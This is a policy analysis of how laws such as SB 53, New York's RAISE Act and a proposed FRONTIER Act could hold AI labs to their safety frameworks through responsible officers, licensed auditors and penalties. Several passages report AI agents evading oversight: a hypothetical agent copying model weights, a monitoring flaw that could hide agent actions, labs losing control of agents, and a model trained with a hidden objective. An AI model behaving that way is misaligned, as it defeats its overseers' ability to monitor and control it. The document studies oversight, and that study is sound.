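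The two findings are compatible because the studies asked different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with strong reputations and asked them about their own work, while Waldman asked the people whose work the officers were supposed to influence. An inspector at an AI lab should follow Waldman and ask engineers when the responsible officer last delayed or changed something. Vague law also seems to help an officer only when the company fears the regulator, which is a reason to write specific duties where the regulator is weak.

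### A clause for release decisions

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any existing law.

> A large frontier developer shall not deploy a frontier model until its responsible officer has signed a decision for that exact version. The officer shall state which danger thresholds the model exceeds, confirm having read the full test results and every unresolved staff objection, and certify that the developer's framework permits release. If the officer refuses, only the board may approve release, by a recorded vote with written reasons. The developer shall send those reasons to the Agency at least 14 days before release.

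Labs are likely to complain that an officer who faces punishment for a bad release and gains nothing from a good one has reason to refuse too often. The board's power to overrule the officer addresses this, but board members who use it have to put their own names to the decision.

A lab could weaken this duty by appointing the head of product as the responsible officer. The clause needs to include the Code's ban on combining the roles, and should also forbid tying the officer's pay to launch dates or sales. The lab could also dismiss an officer who refuses and appoint a more agreeable one. EU data protection law forbids companies to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job. An AI law could copy that rule and require the lab to report any change of officer before the next release.

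Staff could also use the paperwork to get round the clause. They could hand the officer 2,000 pages the evening before a launch, along with 40 sign-offs from junior managers. Requiring the complete file ten working days before launch would give the officer time to read it. Managers could also ask testers to raise objections only in conversation, so that the file contains none. To prevent this, the law could require the officer to ask each lead tester in writing whether they would release the model, and to keep the answers.

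Rewriting the clause won't help if the framework itself is weak, because the officer can read every page, sign honestly and still approve almost anything.

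## Having outsiders check compliance

A responsible officer still works for the lab, so some legislators also want an outsider to check on it. The law can require this person to check whether the lab followed its framework, which is a compliance audit, or whether the framework is good enough, which is an assessment of adequacy. Suppose a framework requires the lab to make 50 attempts to get help with a pathogen from each new model, and allows release if no more than five succeed. A compliance auditor would check the logs for 50 attempts and no more than five successes, while an assessor of adequacy would ask why the lab allows as many as five. The lab could pass its audit every year while releasing models that give real help in one of every ten attempts.

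From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to have a yearly outside audit that checks only whether it followed its framework. According to the National Law Review, the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General get the full report, while the public gets a redacted summary. New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't require a similar audit, though some summaries say it does. Like SB 53, it requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and a developer could truthfully answer that it uses them very little.

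The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. The table compares the two checks as they appear in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Choice | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing assessment |
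|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays | The lab, but the payment can't depend on the result | The lab, from among licensed organisations |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier safety | A licence, which depends partly on the staff's technical qualifications |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions, but the lab may restrict note-taking and copying | Much the same, but security rules must be "narrowly tailored" and the report must state any material limits |
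| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same |
| What officials get | The redacted report | The report at the same time as the lab, and all supporting material on request |
| Liability for mistakes | Ordinary law | Immunity from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes |

The continuing assessment has the better reporting rule. The verifier sends each report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the lab can't ask for a gentler draft before officials see it. In the yearly audit, the lab receives the report first and passes on a redacted copy. A general clause on redactions requires the lab to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy too, but it doesn't mention the Attorney General, who would have to prove a breach in court. Illinois avoids this problem by giving its Attorney General the full report.

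The audit clause has two other weaknesses. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a finding that the lab disputes. The auditor must also say whether the lab has "substantially complied" and describe "material" deviations. A lab that ran 39 of its 40 promised tests might have substantially complied, even if it skipped the test for biological weapons. A drafter could require the auditor to list every deviation and let officials decide which ones matter.

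### Licensing the verifiers

Under the July bill, an organisation that wants a licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes how the organisation will judge labs, prescribe fixes, check that labs make them, and keep up with new technology. It also covers the organisation's subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry.

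The bill doesn't define independence, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, funding and checks on the verifier's own staff. Strict rules could exclude anyone who has recently worked at a lab, including many of the people who know how labs train models, while loose ones could admit assessors who hope for a job at the company they are assessing. A reasonable compromise would be to bar assessors from reviewing a former employer for two years after leaving it, and from joining a lab for two years after reviewing it.

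The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it seriously departed from that plan, if it lost its independence or broke its duties under the act, or if its methods became obsolete. The verifier also loses its licence if models it verified fail to reach an acceptable level of safety. It has a defence in that last case if it identified the fault in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and the failure happened because the lab didn't make them.

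For example, a verifier might report in May that a lab monitors only half of its internal agents, and recommend monitoring all of them within a month. The lab does nothing, and in August an unmonitored agent copies a model's weights to an outside server. The verifier keeps its licence, but it would probably have lost the licence if it had recommended only "further study".

This defence gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults in writing, but it also rewards them for reporting too much. A verifier that lists 60 faults in every report is well protected, but the lab can't tell which three are urgent. Limiting the defence to faults that the verifier ranked as serious would help.

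The licence matters so much because verifiers face few other penalties. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A city that lost its power grid couldn't recover the repair costs from the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to labs. Some immunity makes sense because no small organisation could pay for a disaster costing billions of dollars, and few would apply for a licence if they had to. Capping damages instead, for example at ten times the verifier's yearly fee, would still expose the verifier to a financial loss.

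### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

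- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

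Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors. But Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The regulator also sometimes punished extreme pollution severely, which gave factories a reason to respond to an honest report.

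In Illinois, as in Gujarat's old system, the audited company hires its own auditor. But the state receives the full report, so officials could pay a second auditor to repeat part of the work. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit and bans paying the auditor for a particular result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose the next year's contract.

The bill's continuing assessment comes closer to the new system. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which is similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require these checks to happen regularly or to involve a different verifier, and it doesn't stop a lab from replacing a verifier after a critical report. The illustrative clause below would add more of what worked in Gujarat.

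> The Under Secretary shall assign a licensed verification organisation to each very large frontier developer by lot, for a two-year term, and shall pay it at a published rate from fees collected from those developers. Each year a different organisation, also chosen by lot, shall repeat a randomly selected fifth of the assigned organisation's tests.

The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, so Congress could collect this money the same way. Labs would object that random assignment might give them a verifier that also works for a competitor. The law could let them reject a verifier over a specific conflict of interest, as long as they couldn't keep rejecting verifiers until they got a lenient one.

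Repeat checks like those in Gujarat work better for verifying compliance than for judging whether a framework is adequate. A second auditor can count the same test logs, just as a second technician can measure the same chimney. But two competent assessors might honestly disagree about a framework's adequacy, so conflicting assessments would sometimes reflect a difference of opinion rather than a false report.

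### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, though no law required the reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of that argument.

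*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that case in October. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But the reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

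An assessor can consistently find the current risk acceptable and warn about the next model. Suppose there is at most a 1% chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic plan if it tried. The risk is then at most 1%, even if nobody knows whether the model would try. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, and nobody knows whether it would try, the risk is up to 50%. If a law required the assessor to say only whether the current risk is acceptable, the assessor would answer "yes" and the warning would be left out. The assessor should also have to say what the answer depends on and what change would make it out of date.

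The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor with access only to the public evidence would have missed this.

METR had far more access for another review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Even checking whether a lab had crossed its own threshold took a great deal of judgement. Anthropic had also updated the threshold, according to its list of policy changes.

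This review accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say when redactions affected them, but readers can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

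That is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could read a verifier's full evidence and review a redaction that seemed too broad. The clause should also say what happens if the Under Secretary decides a redaction was improper, because it doesn't expressly require the lab to restore the text.

Outside reviewers can also find specific faults. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for about three weeks in July and August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers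 hadn't verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

All these arrangements depended on the lab's consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but that labs give it access and free use of their models.

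METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, which counts against the idea that these ties decide its conclusions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, said the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Still, a reviewer whose access depends on goodwill has a reason to hold back criticism, even if it never does. The July bill would make access a legal right. Its ban on financial interests wouldn't cover friendships or a shared office, so the rules on conflicts of interest would need to cover them.

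### Judging without settled standards

Industry groups object that auditors would have to make subjective judgements, because there are no agreed standards for auditing AI safety. The July bill requires compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing methods, but no such methods exist yet for much of the work. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same lab, and the lab could face legal trouble because it happened to hire the stricter one.

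The objection is much stronger against assessments of adequacy than against compliance audits. An auditor needs little judgement to check a precise promise, and if a lab promised only "appropriate" testing, the lab is responsible for that vague wording. A drafter could let auditors mark each promise "met", "not met" or "too vague to check", and require the lab to rewrite any promise in the last group within 60 days. This would give the lab a reason to write promises that auditors can check.

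Assessing adequacy will require judgement for years. Financial auditors also make judgements, for example about whether a company can survive another year, but they have detailed standards and a long record of bankruptcies to learn from, both of which AI assessors lack. This is a good reason not to fine a lab just because one assessor disagrees with it, but a weaker reason to have no assessment, since the alternative is to rely on the lab's own judgement, which is just as subjective.

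Evidence from car inspections supports the worry that verifiers will compete by being lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied more than 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and garages that failed cars tended to lose customers. The study was observational, but it suggests that competition can make private inspectors less strict when the customer wants to pass.

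Like King, the nonprofit Fathom, which developed the model of licensed verifiers, answers that the government could revoke a bad verifier's licence. It adds that all verifiers would have to meet one public standard. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But catastrophes are rare, so outcomes provide very little evidence of how good a verifier is. Suppose a lenient verifier approves ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next year. There is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that none of them will, whereas a verifier could lose a client within weeks for being strict.

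A regulator can learn sooner which verifiers miss problems by testing them on models with known faults. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The Under Secretary could require every applicant for a licence to pass a similar test, and repeat it each year with new faults. The results would also show how much access verifiers need to find problems.

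## Making a breach provable and a penalty matter

An auditor can report that a lab broke its framework, but the lab pays no penalty until an official proves the breach in court. The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the act taking effect. Much of it was about three words in a table, which shows how hard a breach can be to prove.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

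The disputed promise is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with columns for capabilities, the risks they create, and safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. That condition appears only in the risk column, which describes models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

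The Midas Project read the last column on its own and concluded that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that a model without long-range autonomy didn't need them. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

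OpenAI's reading has some support. The table calls its safeguards "guidelines", and the framework tells staff to work out how a risk could arise before choosing safeguards against it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, summarised the rule much as the Midas Project later did, but added the word "probably".

An appendix to the framework supports the Midas Project's position. It lists a lack of autonomous capability as one of five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. If a model can meet the requirement by lacking that capability, the requirement presumably applies to such models. If so, OpenAI would have had to make that case in a safeguards report, with evidence.

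The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and used substitutes. It also wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the federal testing body, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found weaknesses in long-horizon planning, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in one test of multi-stage attacks.

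A court would have to answer at least five questions.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Which document was OpenAI's legal framework in February? | What OpenAI had published to comply with SB 53 by then |
| Did the duty depend on long-range autonomy? | The table, the appendix, earlier drafts, and how staff had applied the rule before the dispute |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | The substitute tests, outside evaluations, and records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the question |
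| Was internal use "large-scale"? | Usage logs |
| Were the existing safeguards good enough anyway? | OpenAI's statement that its monitoring, which checked actions only afterwards, wasn't adequate for a safeguards report |

The first question is open because in May OpenAI named a different document as its SB 53 framework. The duty to publish a framework had applied since 1 January, so if the Preparedness Framework wasn't OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, OpenAI would have to point to another one it had published by then.

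The burden of proof could decide the third question. In a civil case, the state normally has to show that its claim is more likely than not. If the duty covers only autonomous models, the state has to prove a capability that nobody can measure well. If a lack of autonomy is a defence, OpenAI has to prove that the model lacks that capability, which is difficult for the same reason. A drafter could settle this by adding "a developer that relies on a model's lack of a capability must prove that lack with tests it completed before release".

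The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There is no publicly known SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the five questions remain unanswered.

### Promises that a lab can rewrite

A second dispute over the same framework followed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if a model reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Several experts thought the models behind the breach had probably done so, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, but pointed out that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to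 dispute, since the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough.

OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had met the standard. It later said it had slowed scaling, including by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. If a model did reach the Critical level, it is debatable whether pausing one kind of training for two weeks counts as halting development.

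In both disputes, the vague wording helped the company that wrote it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded that the 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

OpenAI promises even less in the document it now uses to comply with SB 53, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework copies the definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word and calls it "Tier 3", but omits the promise to halt development and the disputed promise about large-scale internal use. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels.

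When OpenAI announced the new document, it said it was keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". One reasonable argument for keeping the two separate is that a lab will make fewer ambitious promises if it can be penalized for breaking them. But if only the new document is binding, a lab can publish a strict policy while being legally held only to a looser one. California could argue that the documents should be read together, since OpenAI wrote that they "together describe" its practices. It could also argue that breaking the stricter policy made the company's public statements misleading.

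Labs have also loosened their policies openly. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company should track risks long before they become dangerous. The revision also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

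Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that a pause by one careful lab could leave less careful ones in the lead. That argument may be right, but the decision shows that a promise does little to restrict a lab that can withdraw it when keeping it becomes a burden.

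SB 53 requires a lab to publish a justification for a material change to its framework, but no official can reject a bad one. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of a change within five business days of confirming it, which is faster but doesn't give the Office a veto either. The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to limiting such changes. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and, as Rep. Trahan's office notes, define which changes count as material. A lab could still withdraw any promise that goes beyond the minimum.

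The clause below combines three remedies.

> For each danger threshold, a framework shall state the test for reaching it, the safeguards that then apply, and who decides. If a statement has more than one reasonable meaning, the more protective one binds the developer, unless the developer published a clarification at least 14 days before release. A change that weakens a safeguard does not apply to a model whose pre-release testing has begun.

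Under this clause, OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex would have come too late, because the company published it with the model. If a court found both readings reasonable, the Midas Project's would apply. Courts often follow a similar rule in contract law, reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Because a lab might respond by writing as little as possible, the clause also lists what a framework must contain. The clause's last sentence would stop a lab from removing a safeguard that it finds inconvenient during testing.

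A prosecutor also needs to know what the lab believed at the time. The law could require a dated record of each release decision, covering how the lab interpreted its framework, the evidence it used, and any staff disagreement. If the lab couldn't produce the record, the court could presume that its contents would have hurt the lab's case.

Prosecutors then need a quick way to get such records. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the office. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special power to demand documents, so he has to use general subpoenas and go to court if a company resists. Under the EU's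 AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to answer a formal request for information, up to the same maximum as for breaking the Act's other duties. An American law could fine a lab for each day that documents are late.

### Fair notice, intent and the right to sue

A court may reject a lab's reading of a law and still refuse to fine the lab for acting on that reading. The US Constitution requires the government to give people fair notice of what a law forbids before punishing them. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its rules on toxic waste but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the rules hadn't made that reading clear enough. A court could likewise tell OpenAI to follow the Midas Project's reading in future without penalizing it for what it did in February.

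The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an agency wrote the rules General Electric was following, while OpenAI wrote its own and could have removed the ambiguity at any time before the release. A statute warning labs that unclear promises will count against them would further weaken a defence based on lack of notice.

Under SB 53, the state can penalize a lab for breaking its framework without proving that the lab did so deliberately or carelessly. A lab can therefore be liable for an honest mistake, though the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. The EU can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. Negligence is a sensible middle ground for vague duties, but a drafter should apply it with care. If OpenAI's lawyers had advised in good faith that the safeguards weren't needed, the company could argue that following their advice wasn't negligent.

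SB 53 lets only California's Attorney General and whistleblowers sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so The Midas Project couldn't take its allegation to court. New York also rules out private suits. The July FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General sue, along with any state attorney general who opts in, so a lab could not rely on one friendly administration to avoid a lawsuit.

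Under the US Clean Water Act, affected citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice if the government hasn't acted. A similar right to sue AI developers would help when officials are too busy or reluctant to act, but rivals and political opponents could use it to harass labs. A milder version would let anyone submit a documented complaint and require the Attorney General to give a reasoned answer within 90 days. The Midas Project would then at least have learned whether California thought OpenAI's reading was reasonable.

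People harmed by a model may still be able to sue for negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry legal weight in such cases, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not just what was common in the industry. A lab's framework could help show that the lab knew about a precaution and considered it necessary. That gives labs another reason to put less in their frameworks, unless the law sets minimum contents.

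### What the penalties are worth

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company took in $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, about every eight minutes.

Economists usually compare a penalty with the gain from breaking the rule. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance that the lab has to pay it, breaking the rule is profitable when

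G > p × F

The chance p is the probability that officials discover the breach, decide to sue, and win. Suppose a lab would make an extra $100 million in profit by releasing a model a month early without a required safeguard, and p is 20%. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to remove the incentive. The last column of the table applies the formula to this lab, assuming the breach lasts 30 days and the lab had $20 billion in revenue last year.

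| Law | Maximum penalty | Anthropic's time to earn it | Expected penalty for the lab in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | $0.2 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 or 23 minutes | $0.2 million or $0.6 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes for each day of the breach | $6 million |
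| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, if the previous year's revenue was at the same rate | $120 million |

Only the European maximum exceeds the $100 million gain. The American penalties for a single violation would be smaller than the gain even if the lab were certain to pay them. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, but those would also have been too small in this example. The July FRONTIER Act has a separate penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. It also makes wilful disobedience a crime, and a prison sentence may worry an executive more than a fine the company pays.

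The European cap is weaker against a fast-growing company because it is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue for all of 2025 was four times that, or $5.6 billion, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million. The company took in that much about every 22 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A drafter could instead base the cap on revenue over the 12 months before the decision, which would usually be higher for a growing company.

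How a court counts violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation, one per day, or one per employee who uses the model. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, based on $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If each day counted as a separate violation under SB 53, a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. A drafter should state the counting rule so that developers and enforcers can predict the penalty.

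Taking away the lab's profit from a breach has a similar weakness to a small fine. If a court takes the full $100 million but only one breach in five is caught, the lab still comes out ahead on average. The penalty has to be a multiple of the gain to make up for undetected breaches.

Damage to its reputation might add to what a company loses from a breach, but this probably depends on whom the breach hurts. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that American companies caught misreporting their finances lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found almost no reputational loss for polluters. Investors and customers have more reason to avoid a company that cheats them than one that harms strangers. A lab that skips a safeguard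 against biological weapons mostly endangers strangers, so its investors might tolerate the breach unless they expected a lawsuit or a ban.

A court order can cost a developer far more than a fine. If a model brings in a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, an order to stop selling it would cost the company about $46 million a day in revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even an order to install a missing safeguard before the next release would erase the time the company saved by skipping it. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so California has to use other laws to get such an order. Adding "the court may order the developer to suspend or correct the conduct" would make SB 53 much stronger without raising the fine.

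### What enforcers have done so far

California's main case relies on older laws. By the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances (conditions that threaten the public at large), but not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case because the unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, which lets the state use breaches of other statutes.

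The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how it contained its models during tests. It also says the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI answered that the state is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

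Nuisance suits can be expensive for defendants. In 2014 a California court ordered three paint companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing lead paint from homes. An appeals court later narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta may find it harder to show what needs cleaning up, because much of the danger he describes would come from future tests, whereas the lead paint was already on the walls.

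Other officials have started with general powers. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*, citing Reuters, reports that Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states demanding answers about the Hugging Face breach and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The July FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws in place, so it probably wouldn't end cases like these.

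These cases suggest that a narrow AI statute doesn't prevent enforcement when a lab causes visible harm to an identifiable victim. They offer less evidence about what happens when a lab quietly skips a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, as was alleged with GPT-5.3-Codex. That allegation has led to no known penalty.

In Europe, the AI Office's power to seek information and the Commission's power to fine are only four months old, and no fine on a frontier lab is publicly known. A fine within that time would have been unusually quick, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

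## Comparing regulators' in-house technical expertise

Before the European Commission can fine a lab, its officials have to understand the lab's evidence well enough to defend their own reading of it. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office does most of that work. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

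Other counts are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reported 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but that figure is so close to the unit's existing size that it may refer to the same people.

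The table compares the AI bodies with regulators of other technologies. The figures for the medical-device centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) come from agency documents that Stein and colleagues collected. A dash marks where a reliable figure is missing.

| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Yearly budget | What it can examine | Firms covered |
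|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 (June 2026) | – | €46.5 million at its start (2024) | Documents and models, on demand | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU |
| Its safety unit | Over 40 (June 2026) | Most of them | – | The same | Perhaps 10 with the most capable models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under a third of the UK institute's (July 2026) | – | About $15 million, including part of a loan (2026) | Models that labs volunteer | 5 labs with agreements (May 2026) |
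| UK AI Security Institute | – | Over 100 (2025) | £66 million (2025) | Models that labs volunteer | None: it tests but doesn't regulate |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | – | – | – | Disclosure statements and incident reports, from January 2027 | Frontier developers |
| California and Illinois emergency agencies | – | – | – | Reports from labs | Frontier developers |
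| FDA device centre | 1,887 (2018) | 70–90% of its auditing staff | – | Applications, test data and factories | Over 18,000 (2018) |
| FAA aircraft certification | 1,354 (2021) | About 90% | – | Designs, tests and factories | – |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,900 (2023) | – | About $930 million (2023) | Plants, with inspectors on site | 54 power-plant sites |
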